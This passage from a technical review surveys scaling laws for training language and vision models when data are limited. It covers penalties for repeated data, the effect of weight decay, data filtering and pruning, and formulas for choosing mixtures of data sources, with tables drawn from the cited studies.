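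Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the damage directly. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens of web text, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The observed loss was higher than the prediction, and the gap grew faster than the number of extra passes. It was also larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. They therefore added a penalty to the law:

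L = E + A/N^α + B/(r · U)^β + P · (r − 1) · N/U

Repeated tokens count in full towards the data term, and the penalty accounts separately for the harm from repetition, much as the overfitting term does in the law from *Practical Scaling Laws*. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the fit gave P ≈ 0.023. If a model processes 20 tokens per parameter, the standard compute-optimal ratio, in r passes, then N/U is r/20 and the penalty is 0.023 · r(r − 1)/20. The penalty is small for four passes, at 0.014 nats, but grows to 0.06 for eight and a substantial 0.28 for sixteen.

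Two richer versions of the penalty replace the simple ratio N/U. One raises it to a fitted power. The other uses P · (r − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ, with δ ≈ 1.7, κ ≈ 1.3 and γ ≈ 0.64, so each extra pass or parameter does more damage than the last. On runs with repeated data, the simple penalty explained 95 per cent of the variation and the richest version 99 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the effective-data formula. The penalty also fitted better on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, but the gap was smaller, at 94 to 96 per cent against 84 to 87 per cent.

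The next table applies the fitted laws to a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens. The first two loss columns are for ordinary weight decay, and the last is for weight decay ten times as strong.

| Passes | Effective-data formula | Richest penalty law | Richest penalty law, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
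| 4 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 3.11 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 3.08 | 3.41 | 3.18 |

With ordinary weight decay, the penalty law predicts the lowest loss at about eight passes. After sixteen passes the loss is 0.2 nats higher than at eight, whereas the effective-data formula predicts a further small decrease.

### Testing the plans the laws give

A law can fit the data it was fitted to well and still lead to a bad training plan. Lovelace and colleagues checked this by fixing the number of distinct tokens and the compute. For each law, they found the model size and number of passes with the lowest predicted loss, then trained a model with those settings. The table shows the perplexity of these models, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 23 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 23 tokens.

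| Distinct tokens | Compute, in operations | Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data and parameters | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
| | | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| | | Effective data and parameters | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
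| | | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| | | Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| | | Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The plans from the penalty law performed best every time. At 250 million tokens, the gap between the best and worst plans was 0.10 nats. At 500 million tokens, doubling the compute made the models from the other two laws worse, because most of the extra compute went into harmful passes. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Lovelace and colleagues retrained two of the winning models, the perplexities were 22.91 and 18.52, almost exactly the same as before.

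The penalty P was estimated only from runs with models of at most 500 million parameters and corpora of at most 800 million tokens, because the larger runs made only one pass over their data. Every model also used the same learning rate. P therefore applies to one training recipe, although it changed by only 5 per cent when the study was repeated on web text filtered for educational content.

### How much regularisation changes the answer

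Weight decay changed the penalty far more than the choice of text did. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.007, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by more than 96 per cent. In the example with 250 million parameters, the increase from 0.1 to 1.0 raises the best number of passes from about eight to about twelve.

Stronger weight decay also raises the fitted floor of the loss, from 1.84 nats at a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. When each token appeared only once, the compute-optimal loss was higher with a weight decay of 1.0 than with 0.1 at every budget. The stronger setting gives a lower loss only when the lab has enough compute to repeat its data many times. With 250 million distinct tokens, the law predicts that this takes about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19, the best plan with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.34,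 compared with 23.13 for the best plan with ordinary weight decay.

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, tuning weight decay and the number of passes separately for each model. They found that 16 passes worked best for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and 8 for models with 600 million and 1.4 billion. To use extra compute with much less overfitting, they trained several 300-million-parameter models from different random starts and averaged their predictions, instead of training one larger model. Three such models together reached a loss below 3.43 nats, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit for many models was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model made more passes with less weight decay.

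*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* proposes that repeated passes keep improving the fit to the corpus but also amplify noise specific to the dataset, the particular model and the order of training. Averaging several models reduces the damage late in training, and in the paper's experiments on web text it delayed the best stopping point. An average of eight models takes a lot of compute to run, but Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate such an average and kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

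Masking parts of the input also helps. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token from both a normal passage and a copy with random tokens masked, which makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised details of the preceding text. On 100 million distinct tokens, adding this to models that already had strong, well-tuned weight decay lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. On corpora of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the gain is worth about 1.3 times as much distinct data. The method requires a second prediction pass at every training step.

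Xu and colleagues also show how a weakly regularised baseline can mislead. Other researchers had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, cope better with repeated data than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with a weight decay of 0.1, where a diffusion model of 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 nats and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so this second result is best treated as a tie.

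How well the effective-data formula fits also depends on regularisation. On the strongly regularised runs of Lovelace and colleagues, it explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss with repeated data, up from 58 per cent. A formula that levels off seems to describe well-regularised training reasonably well, but poorly regularised training needs one in which the loss can rise.

### Smaller models for more passes, or larger models for fewer?

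Once text runs out, a lab can use extra compute for more passes or for a larger model, and the two main studies give opposite advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend a somewhat smaller model than the Chinchilla law would suggest, trained for more passes. Their formula discounts excess parameters in the same way as repeated tokens, but with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4, so extra parameters lose their value sooner. They applied it to Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained for 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens, and estimated that the best use of the same compute was about 40 billion parameters and 12.75 passes.

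Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues do, and they trace the disagreement to the constants in the formula. Muennighoff and colleagues took the floor, scales and exponents of their law from a fit to C4 runs published with Chinchilla instead of fitting them to their own runs. The Chinchilla and Muennighoff groups prepared C4 differently and used different training code. The borrowed constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation among the single-pass runs, where repetition can't cause any error. The same law explained 99 per cent when it was refitted to 29 of those runs.

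With the borrowed constants, the discount on excess parameters was partly correcting for this error. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the discount with the corrected constants, its value rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which in practice removes it. Without the discount, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

The reanalysis is convincing about the formula, but Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their advice by training models. On 25 billion distinct tokens, with about 10^22 operations, a model with 6.3 billion parameters and 9.7 passes reached a loss of 2.359, while one with 8.7 billion parameters and 7.1 passes reached 2.376. The difference of 0.017 nats is small and may be chance, since each model was trained only once. The smaller model also scored higher on the 19 language tasks, 25.9 against 23.5, but this is weak evidence too,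 because two tasks with 56 and 277 questions account for about 2.1 of the 2.4 points. No comparable test of the opposite advice exists at that scale, since the largest model Lovelace and colleagues tested had 5 billion parameters and their corpora had at most 500 million tokens.

The best split of compute between parameters and passes also depends on regularisation. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10^19 operations, the penalty law gave 3 billion parameters and two passes under ordinary weight decay, and 1 billion parameters and six passes under strong weight decay. The smaller model was much better. The 3-billion-parameter model was slightly worse than a 700-million-parameter model trained with half the compute, so extending the advice to use larger models well beyond the fitted range did not work. A lab should probably strengthen its regularisation before choosing between more parameters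 and more passes, and then measure both options on its own data.

### A ceiling that falls as models grow

Estimates of R*, the constant that limits the value of repetition, vary widely. Muennighoff and colleagues got 15.4. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 on their own runs with ordinary weight decay, 14.0 with strong weight decay, and 23.8 when they used corrected constants to fit the single-constant formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, argue that R* is not a constant.

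They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, and then on up to 120 billion extra tokens that were repeats or paraphrases of the originals. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay, so few of their runs should have suffered from weak regularisation. Their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η · X)^β

where X is the number of extra tokens and η, the effectiveness, is the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one. If η is 1, repeats are as good as new text, and if it is 0 they are worthless. For repeated data, with x = X/U extra passes, they use

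η = (R*/x) · (1 − e^(−x/R*))

This gives the same effective data as the older formula, except that R* now varies with model size and with the number of distinct tokens per parameter:

R* = K · (U/N)^(−0.42) · N^(−0.41)

The ceiling on effective data is still 1 + R* times the corpus. Making a model ten times larger at the same ratio of distinct tokens to parameters cuts R* by about 60 per cent, and so does making the corpus ten times larger for the same model. When Qin and colleagues held R* constant, the typical prediction error rose by about 40 per cent.

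The table gives R* from their fitted constants. No model in the last two rows was part of the fit.

| Parameters | 5 distinct tokens per parameter | 20 per parameter | 80 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 24 | 14 | 7.6 |
| 100 million | 15 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 600 million | 7.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The law divides training into three regimes according to what limits the loss. In the compute-bound regime, more passes would still lower the loss. In the data-bound regime, repetition has reached its ceiling and only new text helps. In the model-bound regime, more data no longer helps and only more parameters do. For example, a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion distinct tokens has a predicted loss of about 2.7 nats after one pass. Unlimited repetition would lower that to about 2.4, and unlimited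 fresh text to about 2.0, so repetition can provide roughly half of the possible improvement. The compute-bound regime narrows as models grow, because the ceiling on repetition falls.

Qin and colleagues suggest repeating data until the extra passes have provided 90 per cent of R*. Extrapolating their law, they conclude that four passes are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 distinct tokens per parameter, and that fewer are better for larger models or corpora.

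This advice rests on models at least five times smaller than the 3-billion-parameter case. In a test of extrapolation, the law was fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models with up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8 per cent. That is a good result over a twentyfold range, but the error is far larger than the 0.5 per cent of loss at stake in the four-pass rule. The published constants, which are rounded, also give nearly six passes for the 3-billion-parameter case, not four.

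The runs of Muennighoff and colleagues test the law of Qin and colleagues at a larger size. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion distinct tokens, the law implies that four passes raise the loss by about 2 per cent compared with fresh data. The measured increase was 0.5 per cent. The two studies used different text and recipes, so this doesn't refute the trend, but it suggests that repetition harms large models less than the extrapolation implies.

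### Repeating text or paraphrasing it

Qin and colleagues compared exact repetition with paraphrasing, which might overfit less because it varies the wording. They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times in styles such as questions, lists of frequently asked questions and tables, and fitted a separate ceiling for this text. With 20 distinct tokens per parameter, paraphrasing had the higher ceiling for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition had the higher ceiling above about 190 million. Between those sizes, the two were too close to separate. For the 600-million-parameter model, repetition was clearly better once there were more than about 8 distinct tokens per parameter.

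As models get larger, the ceiling for paraphrases falls much faster than the ceiling for repeats. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing would be useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more, or for corpora at least four times the compute-optimal size. They tested one fairly small paraphrasing model, and a better one might raise the ceiling.

Their comparison also leaves out the compute for writing the paraphrases, on the grounds that a lab can do this separately from training. This omission matters most in the cases where paraphrasing looks best. Generating one token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion operations, while training a 30-million-parameter model on that token takes about 180 million. Writing the paraphrase therefore takes roughly 19 times as much compute as training on it, although a lab that trains many models on the same text can spread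 that compute across them.

### Outside pretraining

All of these laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from scratch. The four-pass rule doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a small set of examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, with the same number of update steps, many passes over a small set of worked solutions with long written reasoning could be better than one pass over a larger set. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating 200 examples also lowered accuracy on MMLU less than training once on more examples.

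## Is it better to repeat the best data or to add lower-quality data?

Web data vary a great deal in quality, so it may not make sense to repeat a whole corpus equally. Suppose a lab ranks its data by quality, splits them into pools of equal size, and has enough compute to train on six pools' worth of examples. It could make six passes over the best pool, three over the best two, or two over the best three. At first the model learns most from the best pool, but it learns less from each repeat, so eventually a new lower-quality example teaches it more than repeating a good one. When that happens depends mainly on how large the compute budget is compared with the pool.

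### A filter that helps at first and then hurts

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, call this the quality-quantity trade-off. They measured it on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can then classify images by picking the caption that fits best. They compared training on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with training on the 10 per cent of those pairs that passed a popular filter, which keeps a pair only if an existing CLIP model rates the image and caption as a close match. Each model trained on between 32 and 640 million samples, counting repeats.

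At a training budget of 128 million samples, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks, than the model trained on unfiltered data. The first had made ten passes over 12.8 million filtered pairs, while the second had made one pass over all 128 million. The advantage shrank as training continued, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered data produced the better model. By then, each filtered pair had appeared about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

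The best filtering strictness changed in the same way. Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs by how well the image and caption matched. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10 to 20 per cent worked best and keeping the top 40 per cent worked worst. At 640 million samples, the order reversed.

### A law for pools of different quality

Goyal and colleagues start from the usual power law with a floor, error = a · n^b + d, where n is the number of samples processed. They call the negative exponent b the utility of a pool, and they assume that repetition weakens it. In the k-th pass over a pool,

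b_k = b · (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

where τ, the half-life, is the number of passes after which the exponent has halved. Each pass multiplies the error above the floor by (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k), where n_k is the number of samples processed by the end of pass k. The effective-data formula for repeated text instead keeps the exponent fixed and discounts the repeated tokens. Goyal and colleagues rejected that approach because it leads to a contradiction when pools wear out at different rates: the exponent of the mixture would have to change during training.

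Goyal and colleagues divided the best 40 per cent of their data into four pools of 12.8 million pairs and trained on each separately for 2 to 10 passes. The fitted b was −0.18 for the best pool and −0.10 for the worst. After four passes, the utility of the best pool had fallen below that of a first pass over the worst, which implies a half-life of roughly four passes. The worse pools had shorter half-lives, which they interpret as a sign that these pools are less diverse.

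Their theorem predicts the error of a model trained on several data pools together, without requiring that training run. Suppose training alternates between two pools with exponents b₁ and b₂. After n samples, one more sample from each pool multiplies the error by about (1 + 1/n)^(b₁ + b₂). A single pool with exponent b_eff would multiply it by (1 + 2/n)^(b_eff) over the same two samples. These factors are about equal when b_eff is the average of b₁ and b₂. In later passes over the data, each pool's exponent decays before the exponents are averaged.

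The theorem also multiplies each half-life by the number of pools combined. This depends on how CLIP models train, which is by comparing each image with the other captions in its batch. A pool of n pairs therefore offers about n² comparisons, and a pool twice as large takes twice as many passes to exhaust. When Goyal and colleagues fitted the rate at which the half-life grows with the number of pools, direct proportion fit best.

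The next table applies the theorem to three pools with illustrative exponents of −0.18, −0.15 and −0.12, each with a half-life of four passes on its own. It shows the error above the floor relative to its level after a tenth of a pool-size.

| Budget, in pool-sizes | Best pool only | Best two pools | Best three pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| 6 | 53.0% | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| 24 | 50.9% | 45.2% | 46.0% |
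| 48 | 50.9% | 43.9% | 43.6% |

With a training budget six times the size of one pool, three passes over the best two pools narrowly beat both six passes over the best pool and two passes over all three. The third pool is worth adding only at a much larger budget. Much of the benefit of adding pools comes from the combined data's longer half-life. If the half-life stayed at four passes, the best three pools would never overtake the best two in this example.

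Goyal and colleagues' fitted constants give the same kind of schedule. For accuracy on ImageNet, the best choice is to train on the top 10 per cent of the data up to about 100 million samples, the top 20 per cent up to about 350 million, and the top 30 per cent beyond that. The first switch comes after about 8 passes over the top 10 per cent, and the second after about 14 passes over the top 20 per cent. These predictions agreed with the results of models they trained on the combinations. The law also fitted published CLIP models from other researchers, trained on up to 34 billion samples.

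The schedule was derived from one pool and one training recipe. Goyal and colleagues used a single batch size, 4,096, although batch size strongly affects this kind of training. They don't know whether the constants would hold for a pool 100 times larger, and by their argument about comparisons, unfiltered data might not win until much later in a larger pool. They also note that combining pools may change diversity in a more complicated way than the theorem assumes. The direction of the schedule is better supported than its numbers, and it would have to be measured separately for language models, which don't compare pairs.

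### Can careful selection beat the power law?

A lab can also rank examples by difficulty. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues argue in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that error falls slowly with dataset size because most examples in a large dataset are redundant. If a lab could find and discard the redundant ones, error might fall exponentially with the number of examples kept.

Their theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" learns from them. With randomly chosen examples, the student's error falls as 1/D. Suppose instead that a briefly trained probe ranks the examples by their distance from its own boundary, and the student trains only on the closest, which are the hardest. If the lab always keeps the same fraction of examples, error falls exponentially for a while and then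 as 1/D again. To keep error falling exponentially, the lab must keep a smaller and smaller fraction of a larger and larger dataset. The method therefore needs fewer training examples, but the lab still has to collect and rank the ones it discards.

Beating the power law by pruning also requires an accurate ranking of the examples. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 per cent of a very large dataset brings no further gain, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent. Once pruning reaches these limits, the error follows a power law again. Sorscher and colleagues saw something similar with real networks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With a probe trained for only 4 epochs, the error stayed above a power law however they pruned, but with one trained for 40 epochs it fell below.

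Whether to keep hard or easy examples depends on how much data there is to start with. With a small dataset, the student model does better with the easiest examples, which show roughly where the decision boundary lies. Hard examples are useful once the dataset is large enough for the model to have learned that rough boundary. A network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch. A selection rule chosen on a small pilot may therefore be wrong for the full dataset.

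Sorscher and colleagues found that error on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet fell faster than a power law when they kept smaller fractions of larger datasets. The gain on ImageNet was modest at the fractions where they compared ranking methods. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses, which was 90.8 per cent of the time when it was trained on all the images.

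| Share of ImageNet kept | Random choice | Ranked by memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| 70% | 89.1% | 89.8% |
| 60% | 88.2% | 89.0% |

The memorisation score estimates how much a network depends on having trained on an image to classify it correctly, and takes a lot of compute. Sorscher and colleagues also ranked images by distance from the nearest cluster of similar images, which takes much less compute, and reached 90.5 per cent accuracy when they kept 80 per cent of the images. Accuracy varied by about half a point either way between identical runs, so some of the gaps are close to the noise. Every ranking tended to remove some classes almost entirely, so Sorscher and colleagues had to guarantee each class at least half of its fair share of images.

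Training length varied across the experiments. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks trained for 200 epochs on each pruned subset. In the ImageNet scaling runs, every network got as many updates as 105 epochs on the full dataset, which is 1,050 epochs on a tenth of the images. Those runs show that selection can reduce the number of images needed, but they saved no training compute. The ranking comparison in the table used equal epochs. Training longer on the best 80 per cent of ImageNet raised accuracy only from 90.2 to about 90.5 per cent, and restoring roughly half of the updates lost by using the smaller subset was enough to get the whole gain.

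### Why scores fail when little is kept

Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that pruning methods that score each example and keep those passing a threshold fail when they keep 30 per cent of the data or less. This is where the exponential gains should be largest. Even as the dataset grows, the kept examples all come from the region where scores pass, so the model never trains on anything outside it. A random subset keeps the original proportions, so a model trained on it approaches the best achievable error as the dataset grows.

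They prove that, in two-class problems with a sufficiently flexible model, any scoring method that uses the labels fails to reach that error once the lab keeps a small enough share of the data. A second theorem covers a much wider range of models and scores, but shows only that the method fails on at least one data distribution.

In one of Ayed and Hayou's examples, the two classes overlap, so a few points far from the boundary carry the label that is rare there. A score that favours points with large errors selects these. With 20 per cent of the data kept, the labels in the far corners were the opposite of the usual ones, and a model trained on this subset learned the wrong pattern. Sorscher and colleagues' theory has no such points because the teacher's labels are never wrong. Selecting by score did beat the power law when Ayed and Hayou used enough clean data with a flat boundary, but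 it performed poorly when the boundary was curved or the labels were noisy.

Ayed and Hayou tested three scoring methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they kept less than about 30 per cent of the data, all three methods were generally worse than random choice, although one came close to matching it. The 30 per cent figure comes from such experiments; the theorems show only that some threshold exists. Ayed and Hayou computed their scores after only one or five epochs, compared with 20 for Sorscher and colleagues on CIFAR-10, so less accurate rankings may explain part of the disagreement.

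Their remedy is to spend part of the budget on a random sample of the rejected examples and give those examples more weight in training. Suppose a lab keeps 20 per cent of its data and uses a tenth of that for the random sample. The random examples are then 2 per cent of the full dataset and represent the 82 per cent that the score rejected, so each gets 41 times the weight of a selected example. This removed the permanent error in their toy problem, but random choice was still better when they kept only 10 per cent of the data. On images, the corrected methods sometimes beat random choice, but not always by a significant margin, and the best size for the random sample was hard to find. Whether such a correction can beat the power law remains open.

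The argument assumes a model of fixed size, as classical learning theory does, and concerns classification and regression on fairly clean data. Standard filters for web text keep far less than 30 per cent of the data and still improve language models at ordinary training budgets, probably because a raw crawl contains much more useless material than CIFAR-10 does.

### Repeating the best text at ordinary budgets

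*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari et al., 2025) tested this choice on language models. It compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-baseline, which contains roughly the top 10 per cent of RefinedWeb's documents, as ranked by a classifier. A lab can therefore process the same number of tokens by making about ten passes over DCLM-baseline or one over RefinedWeb.

Ten passes over the strict dataset gave better models at every compute budget tested, provided the weight decay was raised. The table shows scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters that processed 252 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, or 20 tokens per parameter. Each score is an average over 22 language tasks, adjusted for guessing.

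| Passes | Distinct tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten passes. Fang and colleagues suggest raising it in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, which would slightly more than triple it for ten passes, but doubling worked better in this table.

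The strict dataset could also be usefully repeated more times when models processed more tokens per parameter. The gains from further passes shrank in much the same way on all three datasets tested, so the strict dataset did better because it started ahead, not because it was more repeatable.

In this comparison, they made at most one pass over the looser dataset. They expect that if data were much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-baseline, the same reversal that Goyal and colleagues found with images.

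### No filter at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked for that reversal by removing the limit on compute. They took random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, filtered them in five ways, and trained models of many sizes on each version until more training stopped helping. They tuned weight decay and training length for each model size. Their main measure was the average loss on three other text datasets.

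On a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered data gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. The lowest loss was 3.37 nats, from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on all the data. The unfiltered data beat the data from all five filters only when models had about 330 million parameters or more. With 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever beating the data from four of the filters.

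The strict filters left very little text in these tests. RefinedWeb's rules kept 13 per cent of the sample, about 87 million tokens, and DCLM-baseline's kept 2.1 per cent, about 14 million. A 1-billion-parameter model can't learn much from 14 million tokens, however good they are, so this result is partly due to the sample being far smaller than a real crawl.

Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on larger samples. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered data gave better results than the filtered data after about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. The compute needed to reach this crossover grew faster than the sample, because larger samples also contained more filtered text. Larger models reached the crossover in fewer epochs, and an 80-million-parameter model never reached it on the largest sample.

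Extrapolating to the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered data would outperform filtered data at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run in their comparison and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They reached similar figures whether they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter or four epochs. At 10^30 operations, the first assumption implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes over the crawl, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates extrapolate from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full crawl.

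Their other experiments suggest why large models can tolerate poor text. They added documents with their words in random order. This hurt a 15-million-parameter model, but with enough training a 330-million-parameter model did better with most amounts of shuffled text than without it. A shuffled document still shows which words occur together. Adding strings of invented words did little harm to large models. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough network can handle good and bad text in separate parts, whereas in a small network the two compete for the same capacity. They expect text that looks reliable but is false to do real harm, because a model can't tell it apart from good text. In a small check of pages on four exam subjects, pages supporting the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it.

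The two language studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues fixed the number of tokens processed, which is how most labs work, while Mohri and colleagues asked what a dataset could yield with unlimited compute. The studies also measured different things. Mohri and colleagues cite a finding by others that classifier-based filtering can raise scores on test questions without lowering the loss on high-quality text, so comparing losses may understate how much filtering improves benchmark scores. At today's budgets, the evidence favours filtering the data and repeating it, with a looser filter as the number of passes grows. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly recommends that labs use classifiers to remove bad data at scale instead of selecting a tiny subset of the best data.

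### Repeating some documents more than others

A lab can vary the number of copies of each document according to its quality score, instead of repeating everything above one cut-off equally. Fang and colleagues tested this using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. When they could select from 3.8 trillion tokens, taking one copy of each of the best documents gave the highest score, 46.1 on the 22 tasks (now on a scale of 100), against 44.4 for a random selection.

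With only 280 billion tokens to select from, many of them duplicates, the best plan was to give the top documents up to five copies and the others progressively fewer. It scored 41.2. Using five copies of only the best documents scored 40.4, as did using as many different documents as possible. The difference is small, but all three plans scored far above a random sample that kept the original duplicates, which scored 34.1.

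## How should a budget be shared among several plentiful data sources?

A lab that wants one model to handle prose, code and scientific papers must choose what fraction of the training tokens to draw from each source. This fraction is the source's mixture weight, h. The choice is simplest when every source has more text than the run can use, because the run then doesn't have to repeat any text.

Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, predicted error from the size and composition of the training set, using a rational function (one polynomial divided by another) fitted to only a few training runs. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe this set-up as a fixed mixture of sources, such as categories of Amazon reviews, whose excess loss changes as the dataset grows. Hashimoto's predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation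 in error on two standard tasks, even well outside the range of the fitted runs. On translation and question answering they explained about 83 per cent, while many simpler methods did worse than random.

### Four formulas for the loss on one source

Researchers working on language models usually fit a formula for the held-out loss L_i on each source i, then average the formulas over the sources they care about. RegMix uses a regression on the mixture weights. Ye and colleagues proposed an exponential law, and Ge and colleagues proposed a law called BiMix. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) adds a mixture term to the Chinchilla form.

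| Law | Loss on source i | Assumption about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix, linear version | w_0 + Σ w_j·h_j | An extra percentage point of source j always changes the loss by the same amount |
| Ye and colleagues | c_i + k_i · exp(Σ t_ij·h_j) | An extra percentage point of source j always changes the loss above the floor by the same proportion |
| BiMix | (B/D^β + E) · C/h_i^γ | Only the weight of source i matters |
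| Additive law | E_i + 1/(Σ C_ij·h_j^γ_ij) + A/N^α + B/D^β | Every source can matter, and the mixture's effect is the same at every scale |

The sums run over all sources j, and the other letters are fitted constants. Taken literally, the linear version gives poor advice, because a linear function is lowest at a corner and so the predicted best plan puts the whole budget into one source. In practice, RegMix often uses decision trees instead, which can fit nonlinear relationships. According to *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026), a lab using RegMix trains a small model on each of many random mixtures, fits the regression, and uses it to pick the best of a large pool of simulated mixtures.

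Shukor and colleagues object that when BiMix predicts the loss on one source, it treats all the others as interchangeable. Training on Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, might greatly improve a model's performance on code while training on old novels doesn't improve it at all, but BiMix predicts the same loss on code whichever of the two fills the rest of the mixture. It also predicts an infinite loss on any source with a weight of zero.

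In the additive law, the mixture changes the loss floor but not how fast loss falls with more data or a larger model (*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, 2026). The best weights are therefore the same at every scale. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a joint law in which A and B depend on the mixture too, so the best weights can change with N and D.

### How well the formulas predict

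Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to 160 runs on SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources. The models had 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained on up to 46 billion tokens. They then used the fitted laws to predict the losses of 3-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with four mixtures that the fit had not used. The average error was 1.4 per cent for the additive law and 1.3 per cent for the joint law. The additive law's error ranged from 0.3 per cent on C4 to 4.5 per cent on Wikipedia.

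They compared the additive law with its rivals on 84 mixtures of four sources, using a model with 200 million parameters. They fitted each law to 25 mixtures and tested it on the other 59. The table gives the average error in per cent. The first three columns use a run length of 8 billion tokens, and the last two use several run lengths.

| Source | Additive | Exponential | Linear | Additive, several lengths | BiMix, several lengths |
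|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.35 | 0.26 | 2.26 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| PG-19 (old books) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

BiMix did worst on GitHub and Stack Exchange, where other sources are most likely to matter. The additive law was not always the best, since another version of the exponential law reached 0.14 on Wikipedia.

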